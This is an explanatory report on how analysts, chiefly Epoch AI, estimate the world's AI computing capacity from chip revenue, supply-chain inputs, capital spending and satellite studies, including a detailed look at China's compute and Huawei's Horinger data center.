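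A November 2026 Sierra Club report, described by Biz New Orleans, counted 351 GW of gas plants planned or under construction in the United States. It estimated that nearly 250 GW of new gas capacity, including proposed on-site generation, could be tied to data centers. The Sierra Club campaigns against gas plants, and its total, like a grid connection queue, includes projects that may never be built.

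### What governments collect directly

The US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, has long asked utilities how much electricity they sell to homes, businesses and factories, but these broad categories don't separate out data centers. In 2026 the agency began surveying data centers directly, which could capture their actual electricity use, including power they generate themselves. Published totals would help check national estimates but wouldn't identify individual sites.

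Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report data to a European database, including their installed IT power, electricity consumption and water use. A site with about 240 Nvidia GPUs in GB200 racks would meet that threshold. The public sees only national and EU totals, which combine ordinary data centers with those that have AI chips.

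State rules mostly apply before a site opens. Texas's law requires large customers to disclose duplicate requests and their backup generators. The generator information could help a grid operator estimate a site's peak power, as analysts do from air permits. However, the disclosures go to the utility and the grid operator, and outsiders may never see them.

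## Chip sales and supply-chain estimates

Satellite images, permits and utility filings describe individual sites, so totals built from them leave out any site that nobody has found. Chip companies' financial accounts cover the chips at those sites too, because a few designers supply nearly all AI chips. The accounts can be used to estimate how much AI computing capacity exists in the world, but they don't show where each chip went.

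Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of sales estimates by chip type and quarter. It is meant to count chips that customers have received and could install, so its totals include chips that are not yet running.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia publishes its data center revenue every quarter and separates networking equipment from "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them. It doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number for each type of chip:

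number of chips = compute revenue × share of the chip type ÷ average price

The share comes mainly from what Nvidia tells investors each quarter, and the price from press reports and analysts.

Nvidia's fiscal 2024, which ran from February 2023 to January 2024, is a good example because one chip dominated it. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion. The H100 accounted for about 80% of that, and the rest came mostly from the older A100 and from versions of both chips for China. Epoch AI's range for the average H100 price in 2023 is $27,000 to $35,000, with a central value of about $30,700:

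$38.9 billion × 0.80 = $31.1 billion

$31.1 billion ÷ $30,700 = about 1.01 million H100s

This is slightly too high because compute revenue includes software and cloud services, which Epoch AI estimates at 1 to 5% of the total. Subtracting 3% gives about 983,000. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's data add up to only 889,000 H100s for calendar 2023. Sales were growing so fast that shifting the year by one month to match Nvidia's fiscal year adds roughly 150,000 chips.

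The price has the largest effect on the result:

| Average price | Where the price comes from | H100s in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | SemiAnalysis, for GPUs in an eight-GPU server, May 2023 | 1.30 million |
| $27,000 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.15 million |
| $30,700 | Epoch AI's central value | 1.01 million |
| $35,000 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 0.89 million |
| $40,000 | High end of analysts' estimates, according to CNBC | 0.78 million |

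By comparison, lowering the H100's share from 80% to 75% would reduce the count by only 6%.

The average H100 price is uncertain, partly because large customers negotiate discounts and the chips were scarce in 2023. Server sales also complicate the estimate because an eight-GPU server sells for about 38% more than the GPUs inside it. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in such a server, the same revenue would represent only about 735,000 chips. But most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that Nvidia's own servers made up 20% of its data center revenue in 2023. The parts around the GPUs would then account for less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price range to allow for these parts rather than modeling them separately.

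For sales from late 2024 onward, capacity estimates also depend on how revenue is split between chip generations. In 2025, $1 billion bought about 39,000 H100s or H200s at an average of $25,600 each, or about 27,000 GPUs in GB200 systems at roughly $37,000 each, which have the computing capacity of 68,000 H100s. Assigning revenue to the wrong generation therefore changes the estimated capacity by a factor of 1.7, even if both prices are right.

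Epoch AI's chip price assumptions also depend partly on Nvidia's occasional statements about total shipments. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model produced a higher count of H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought its total back close to the earlier estimate. The adjustment was reasonable, but it makes Nvidia's totals a weaker test of the model.

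### Google's TPUs: a supplier's revenue

Google uses most of its TPUs itself or rents them out through its cloud, so it has no chip revenue to divide by a price per chip. It buys the chips from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into physical chips and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI therefore starts its estimate with Broadcom's accounts.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal year 2024. Its executives said roughly 65 to 70% of this came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking, which puts custom chips at about $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the main customer besides Google, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom. That leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google's TPUs.

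TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI estimates what each one costs Broadcom to produce. It adds up the cost of the processor silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adjusts for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to produce. At a gross margin of 50%, Google would pay $10,000 per chip, so $1 billion would buy 100,000 chips, compared with about $14,300 per chip and 70,000 chips at a margin of 65%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

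The mix of generations is just as uncertain, because Google doesn't publish it:

| TPU | Median price | Chips for $1 billion | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 192,000 |

A dollar spent on the TPU v6e bought three times as much computing capacity as one spent on the v5e, so estimates of total capacity depend heavily on when production switched. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI assumed faster switches between generations and lower Broadcom margins. Its estimate of total TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

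Isolating TPU revenue has since become harder. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom was increasing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, so an analyst can no longer subtract one known customer's revenue and attribute the rest to Google.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter by number of chips and doubled by computing capacity. The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is slightly above the v7's 2.3, which fits the report in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the newer v8i.

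Broadcom's revenue gives a rough check on Epoch AI's count of 800,000 TPUs. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the fiscal quarter that ended around the start of August, and a forecast of $21.7 billion for the next. Prorating these gives about $20 billion for July through September. If networking took 40%, as Broadcom had forecast for the spring, custom chips would bring in $12 billion. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 80% of the custom chip revenue. That is compatible with Epoch AI's assumption earlier in the year that Google accounted for 85% of this revenue, but the test is weak because Epoch AI's count probably rests on the same Broadcom revenue.

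### Amazon's Trainium: a company statement

Amazon also uses its own chips in its data centers, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from TPUs. Amazon's and its suppliers' accounts are therefore not much help in estimating Trainium volumes.

Epoch AI at first relied on its estimates for Amazon's two large data centers for Anthropic. It put about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison County, Mississippi, at the end of 2025. To get from these sites to a world total, it had to estimate what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips they held (70 to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60 to 90%):

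1.03 million ÷ (0.85 × 0.90) = 1.35 million

1.03 million ÷ (0.70 × 0.60) = 2.46 million

Even with the chip counts at both sites fixed, these two shares give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI first published an estimate of about 2.5 million, and in a note in its January 2026 data it was relatively confident that shipments had exceeded 2 million.

On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, cutting its estimate by more than 40%. If the estimates for the two sites are right, those sites held about three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a higher share than Epoch AI had assumed.

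Amazon's statement is also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or operating. The figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Amazon said "over" 1.4 million on its earnings call. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10%, much smaller than the uncertainty in its earlier method.

The statement also doesn't cover other Amazon chips. In early 2026, Epoch AI left the new Trainium3 out of its Amazon total for lack of evidence, so the total may be too low. Estimates of the number of older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips range from 200,000 to 1 million, but these chips are so much slower that even 1 million would provide only about a fifth of the computing capacity of Amazon's own chips.

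### AMD: revenue again, with less detail

AMD sells its Instinct AI chips to other companies, so the revenue method works in principle, but its reported data center revenue also includes ordinary server processors. AMD did say that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, which gives Epoch AI a firm starting point for that year.

The estimates for 2025 are weaker. In the third quarter, AMD reported $4.34 billion in data center revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that 40 to 53% of it, or $1.7 to $2.4 billion, came from Instinct GPUs. If all of that had come from the new MI350X at $22,000 to $25,000 each, AMD would have sold 68,000 to 109,000 chips. The actual mix included older and cheaper models, which would raise the number.

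### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The first is logic silicon, the part that does the calculations, which factories make on round wafers about 30 centimetres across. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the logic. Finally, a process called advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC's version, used for nearly all high-end AI chips, has the name CoWoS, for "chip-on-wafer-on-substrate". Output can't exceed what the scarcest input allows:

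maximum number of chips = smallest of (logic limit, packaging limit, memory limit)

Epoch AI estimates how much of each input the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. For packaging, the formula is:

packaging wafers = number of chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. The logic formula also includes the yield of the silicon, and the memory formula uses the amount and price of HBM in each chip.

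The total supply of each input needs its own estimate. TSMC publishes revenue for each manufacturing process, so Epoch AI divides its revenue from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion, by about $20,000 a wafer. That gives 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC makes 90% of them. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for TSMC. For packaging, analysts reported a capacity of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI assumes steady growth between those dates. For memory, Epoch AI divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share, then checks the result against published annual totals.

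The share of supply used by the four designers shows which input was scarce:

| Quarter | Share of packaging capacity | Share of high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production around the turn of 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly, and by the end of the year memory was scarcer. Logic silicon was not a limit in 2024 or 2025, because the four designers used only about 10% of the advanced supply in 2025 and Apple alone probably used more of the newest type than they did. An analyst who tracked only packaging in late 2025 would have greatly overestimated how many chips the memory supply allowed.

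Memory became scarce partly because newer chips use much more of it. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB. At $15 per gigabyte, the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2025, worth $11.2 billion, would have been enough for 9.3 million H100s or 2.6 million B300s. Those B300s would provide about 6.6 million H100e, so when memory is the limit, a newer generation can lower the maximum total in H100e.

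These shares depend on the sales estimates, so they cannot independently confirm that the estimates are right, but they can show that an estimate is too high. If the four designers used 99% of packaging capacity in early 2025, chip counts 10% higher would have required more capacity than existed. Uncertainty in the supply figure limits this test, and the reported range for the end of 2024 extends about 7% in either direction. The test is more reliable over the whole of 2025. In Epoch AI's simulations, estimated demand almost never exceeded packaging supply and exceeded memory supply in about 5% of runs.

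Some of the memory outside these shares went to untracked buyers. Epoch AI links the large unexplained portion in late 2024 partly to Chinese companies stockpiling memory before US export controls.

### What the supply chain reveals before chips ship

Factories use these inputs weeks before a chip designer records a sale. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, 10/13 (77%) of the logic wafers for those sales were finished in the previous quarter. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI uses a rounded share of two thirds.

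If a company sells 1 million chips between April and June, about 770,000 used logic wafers completed before April, and about 667,000 had entered packaging by then. A packaging shortage in January therefore starts to reduce sales in March. If buyers need another quarter to install the chips, the effect reaches working data centers around June. Real lags vary, and Epoch AI gives 8 to 14 weeks for logic and 6 to 10 weeks for packaging.

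Factory expansion plans give longer notice of changes in chip supply. Analysts expect TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If capacity grows steadily, its 2026 average would be about 1.6 times the 2025 average. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, added packaging capacity would account for less than two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The rest would have to come from more computing power per packaging wafer or fuller use of packaging capacity.

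Inventories are another early sign. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accountants value these at production cost, so dividing them by the selling price would give far too few chips. Epoch AI subtracts $2.45 billion for about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock, then attributes 70 to 80% of the remainder to data center GPUs. That leaves about $4.8 billion, or about 740,000 unsold GPUs at the B200's production cost of roughly $6,400. The real number is probably lower, because most were likely B300s, which contain more memory and cost more to make.

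Finished chips aren't always sold. In April 2025, new US export restrictions left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, which it made for the Chinese market, and it recorded a $1.9 billion loss on them. These chips used memory and packaging capacity but weren't counted in that period's revenue, so a sales forecast based only on component supply would have been too high.

Orders can show a change before inventories do. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in August 2025 that Broadcom's TPU orders for 2026 had risen sharply, and in September that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. SemiAnalysis made these claims while advertising its service, and a firm has little reason to publicize its wrong predictions. Still, the case shows that someone with supplier contacts can learn of a large purchase about two months before the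 public does, and well before the chips arrive.

### Analysts with private methods

SemiAnalysis and other research firms sell estimates of chip orders, prices and production. Banks such as JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley publish similar figures for investors. Some of these firms and banks have access to suppliers that public researchers lack, but outsiders usually can't see how the estimates were calculated.

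Public models depend heavily on these firms. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for H100 prices, packaging capacity and the cost of a Trainium2, so any agreement between its results and theirs comes partly from shared inputs. When they disagree, the reason is often impossible to find. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs used 81,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while JPMorgan's estimate for Broadcom is 96,000. JPMorgan's figure may include Broadcom's chips for other customers, such as Meta, but without knowing its method, readers can't tell whether that explains the gap.

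Private estimates can still be more accurate than public ones. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million, the number Amazon announced a year later. The match is partly circular because Epoch AI derived the 300,000 from Amazon's total, but the forecast was clearly closer than the first estimate based on data centers. The advantage of a public model is that others can find its mistakes. Epoch AI publishes its code and a list of its revisions, so outsiders can see that it cut its Trainium2 figure by more than 40%.

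### Checking the count against spending

Chips and data centers cost so much that the count should be consistent with what the largest buyers spend. Epoch AI estimated the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center at $35 billion when it had about 910 MW of IT power, which is roughly $38 billion per gigawatt. Dividing a company's capital expenditure by that cost gives a ceiling on the capacity it could have added:

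maximum new IT power = capital expenditure ÷ $38 billion per GW

According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $110 billion, Google's was $90 billion and Meta's was $72 billion, and Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Together the four companies could have added about 8.1 GW.

The sales estimates are below that ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, which would need about 8.3 GW of IT power if they were all GPUs in GB200 systems. It also estimates that the four companies and Amazon owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of the year. If they bought the same share of the chips sold in 2025, those chips would need about 5.9 GW. That fits under the ceiling, but an estimate a third higher would too, and including Amazon's spending would raise the ceiling further.

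Capital expenditure sets only a loose ceiling on a company's AI chip purchases because it also pays for ordinary cloud servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. Companies also pay for land and buildings long before they install any chips, so part of one year's spending goes toward capacity that opens later.

A company with cheap chips of its own can build more than the calculated ceiling. A gigawatt of GB200 systems needs about 478,000 GPUs, which would cost roughly $18 billion at $37,000 each. A gigawatt of Trainium2 needs about 1.15 million chips, which would cost only $4.6 billion at Amazon's estimated cost of $4,000 each. A company that rents its buildings can also exceed the ceiling. Oracle has said that the vast majority of its capital expenditure goes on computing equipment. At about $3.35 million per GB200 rack, $35 billion would buy up to 1.6 GW of servers, compared with 0.9 GW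 at the full cost.

Capital expenditure is a better check on purchase estimates for companies that mainly buy Nvidia chips. Epoch AI compared its estimates of Microsoft's and Meta's Nvidia purchases with the companies' capital expenditure. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling share of Meta's spending, which seemed unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. This improved the estimate of who bought the chips but didn't change the number sold.

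Spending growth is also a poor measure of growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest companies' capital expenditure had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 1.6-fold a year. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and AI took a growing share of the spending.

### The world total

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that designers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were operating by then, assuming a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total sold of more than 15 million. Nvidia had not yet reported its sales for the quarter ending in January, which probably explains much of the increase.

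Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Applying that factor to the total would give a range of 13 to 30 million H100e. The interval for the total should be narrower because errors for different companies partly cancel, but a mistake in the price of Nvidia's latest chips would affect a large part of the total.

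Two simplifications have smaller effects. The database ignores retired chips, but the chips it lists for 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e, so removing them all would lower the total by 8%. It also leaves out some designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Epoch AI thinks their chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If sales in the first three quarters of 2026 followed that trend, they added about 16 million H100e, bringing the total to roughly 36 million at the end of September. This extrapolation may be too high, because Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed. That evidence was not statistically significant, however, and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from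 its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

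## Estimating the buildout in China

Sales estimates for US chips start from the accounts of listed companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, and estimates for US sites rely heavily on permits and utility dockets. Both kinds of record are scarce in China. Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, is not listed on a stock exchange. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) bases its timeline for the company's data center in Inner Mongolia on satellite images, company disclosures, the cooling model and chip data, and uses no air permits or utility filings.

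| Evidence in the United States | Substitute in China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits and utility dockets | Local government announcements, state tenders, provincial plans | Seldom include generator ratings or megawatts |
| Chip revenue in company accounts | Analysts' counts of Huawei chips, built up from components | Counts for 2025 differ by a factor of four |
| Owners' statements of chips and power | Official computing totals, job advertisements | Totals often lack a unit that analysts can compare |
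| Satellite images | Satellite images | Roofs often hide the transformers in substations |

Government plans narrow the search for data centers. A national program, "East Data, West Computing", moves them to regions with cheap land and power. One of these regions is Inner Mongolia, where the Horinger New Area has 62 data center projects at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

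### Official totals

Chinese authorities publish computing capacity in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second), often without the length of the numbers involved. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same total can stand for two very different fleets:

| Official total | Petaflops | H100e if 8-bit | H100e if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger New Area, AI computing only | 146,000 | 74,000 | 148,000 |
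| Inner Mongolia, all computing, August 2026 | 363,000 | 183,000 | 367,000 |
| China, AI computing, end of 2025 | 1,590,000 | 803,000 | 1,607,000 |

The national figure comes from a government speech that a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The official total for Horinger is more plausibly in 16-bit than 8-bit arithmetic, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site there alone does 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit, which is more than that total. If the total is in 16-bit, Huawei's site accounts for about 55% of it.

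Other targets are measured in 32-bit operations. Hanso (2025) gives the national goal for 2025 as 300 exaflops (300,000 petaflops) in that format. An H100 does only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the goal would equal about 4.5 million H100s. However, the goal covers ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

Official totals also measure installed capacity, which may be idle. ABC Color cites an estimate by the internet company Tencent that GPUs in Chinese computing centers run at less than 30% of capacity on average.

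Company announcements in China, as in the United States, can mix plans with finished buildings. In August 2026, the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned 2 GW and room for a million GPUs, according to the state media report *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (Global Times, 2026). SemiAnalysis visited in September and found 120 MW built, with 800 MW of IT capacity planned by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

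### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published for Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates the campus's computing capacity.

They bought high-resolution images and first excluded the North zone, where the roofs have few or no cooling towers. AI servers would need much more cooling than that, so those buildings probably hold ordinary computers. That left four apparently complete buildings, whose IT power they estimated at 286 MW using the cooling model.

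Estimated operating capacity is much lower, at 170 MW, for two reasons. Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the Horinger New Area, which reduces the four buildings to about 216 MW. One building also showed no sign of operation. At the other three, several cooling-tower fans had coloured fringes in the images, which suggests that they were turning, and vapour appeared above the towers of one building.

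To estimate the chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs a chip four months after its sale and matched each building's opening date to the chips on sale at that time. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips. On paper a 910C equals 0.76 H100e and a 910B about 0.34:

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 = about 82,500 H100e

The published estimate, presumably calculated from unrounded inputs, is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It depends heavily on the occupancy rate, which describes the whole area, including half-empty halls with other owners. If Huawei had filled its racks, the estimate would be about 107,000. The estimate could also be too high, because DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C delivers only about 60% of an H100's performance.

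Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared the power estimate with two rough benchmarks, the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and that of the backup generators (230 MW). If both are facility power, dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 253 and 192 MW of IT power. Both are less than the 286 MW from the cooling model, but either is enough for the 170 MW in operation.

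| Date | Event | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing starts after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 | Building 2 operating (estimate) | 216 | 104,000 |
| 17 February 2028 | Building 6 operating (estimate) | 351 | 141,000 |

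The dates are when the images were taken, so the buildings may have opened earlier. For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September and added three months for installing servers. The announcement is the closest equivalent to a US permit in the estimate, but it gives no power capacity.

Building 6 is supposed to hold 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes they will be the 950DT model, at about 0.5 H100e each, and again applies the 76% occupancy rate. On these assumptions, the building would add 37,000 H100e and use 135 MW, or 274 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 for the three buildings now operating. Power at the site would grow by 63% from the end of 2026 to early 2028, but computing capacity by only 36%.

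### Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises the study with a single number: Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The figure dates from 6 November 2026 and matches the estimates for that day, but both sites are growing:

| Date | Horinger (H100e) | Colossus 2 (H100e) | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2026 | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7.3% |
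| 30 November 2026 | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
| Late December 2026, if Colossus 2 stays the same | 104,000 | 1,475,000 | 7.1% |
| Early 2028, if Colossus 2 stays the same | 141,000 | 1,475,000 | 9.6% |

A year earlier, Epoch AI had projected 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, which would have made the share 6%. The uncertainty about Horinger affects the share more than any of these changes, since its confidence interval alone gives a range of 3 to 13% on 6 November.

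On that date, Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity but 7% of its computing capacity, because the Nvidia systems at Colossus 2 provide about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. Neither would come close to Colossus 2, although a site the search missed could be larger.

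### Counting Huawei's chips

The estimate for Horinger depends on how many chips Huawei has sold, and analysts disagree about that. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, collected several forecasts for 2025, which were far below the later counts:

| Source of the 2025 figure | Chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, June 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips made in China |
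| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's production |
| SemiAnalysis, as cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips, limited by memory |
| SemiAnalysis, in its study of Huawei's production | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |

The high figures come from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware gives a similar one, about 812,000. The main disagreement seems to be over parts that Huawei obtained abroad. Chinese factories made little high-bandwidth memory, so a forecast based on their output alone would be low. But Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign memory, as well as chip dies that TSMC had made for it.

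SemiAnalysis puts the TSMC stockpile at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which uses two dies. This makes it possible to test the sales counts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 600,000 of the 910B and 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026:

600,000 + 2 × 907,000 = 2.41 million dies

If packaging losses were below 17%, the TSMC dies could have covered all of these sales without any from a Chinese factory. The supply of logic dies therefore doesn't rule out the high counts, and memory remains the tighter constraint.

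Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's 2026 output of Ascend chips from the memory available for each model. It estimates that Huawei can make 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory; 430,000 of the 910C, using foreign stock; and 320,000 of the 950DT, using Chinese or smuggled high-bandwidth memory. The total of 1.5 million agrees with Huawei's own expectations, as reported by The Wall Street Journal. It amounts to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output.

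### Legal, smuggled and offshore chips

Huawei's chips are only part of the computing capacity available to Chinese companies, which also use foreign chips at home and rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's count in 2026 covers all of these:

| Category | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
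| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal sales are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia reports its revenue from China, which Epoch AI converts into chips. Until April 2025, most of these chips were H20s. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e, so they add up to 224,000 H100e.

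Smuggled chips don't appear in published accounts, so their number has to be estimated. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The median was 240,000 before news emerged of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests how much it depends on the smuggling that is discovered.

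Offshore capacity is the largest category and the least certain. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centers without importing them. In the largest known case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, through Oracle. ChinaTalk added up ranges for such projects, used tender documents and other reports for sites in other regions, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. No direct evidence supports that multiplier.

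The figure may also be out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on renting offshore chips to Chinese firms and that data centers in the region now have spare capacity.

Published totals differ partly because they count different chips. ChinaTalk's first three categories cover chips in China and add up to 1.8 million H100e. The official national total is close to that, at 1.6 million, if it is in 16-bit arithmetic. Including chips abroad raises ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million. McGuire found no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's offshore estimate because a Chinese company can rent chips that Oracle owns. Adding ChinaTalk's total to an estimate of Oracle's fleet would count those chips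 twice.

The date matters too. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and Epoch AI's later figure of 907,000 would add almost 200,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk calculated the range for its total by adding the low ends of the four categories and then the high ends, which makes the range too wide if the errors are unrelated. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese models need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within a factor of ten.

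### DeepSeek's chips

Even one company's chips are hard to count, as is the case with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of openly available models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the investment firm High-Flyer, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2023, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). That is roughly 3,200 H100e.

In December 2024, DeepSeek stated that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days. Many readers took this as a measure of the company's resources, but it covered only the final training run. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. An H800 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so the fleet comes to much less than 50,000 H100e:

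10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

The two figures are compatible, because a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run.

A third figure appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that he put DeepSeek's compute at roughly 20,000 H100e. If that is right, and the fleet has not shrunk since early 2025, SemiAnalysis's estimate for that period was too high. The transcript also mentions an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs.

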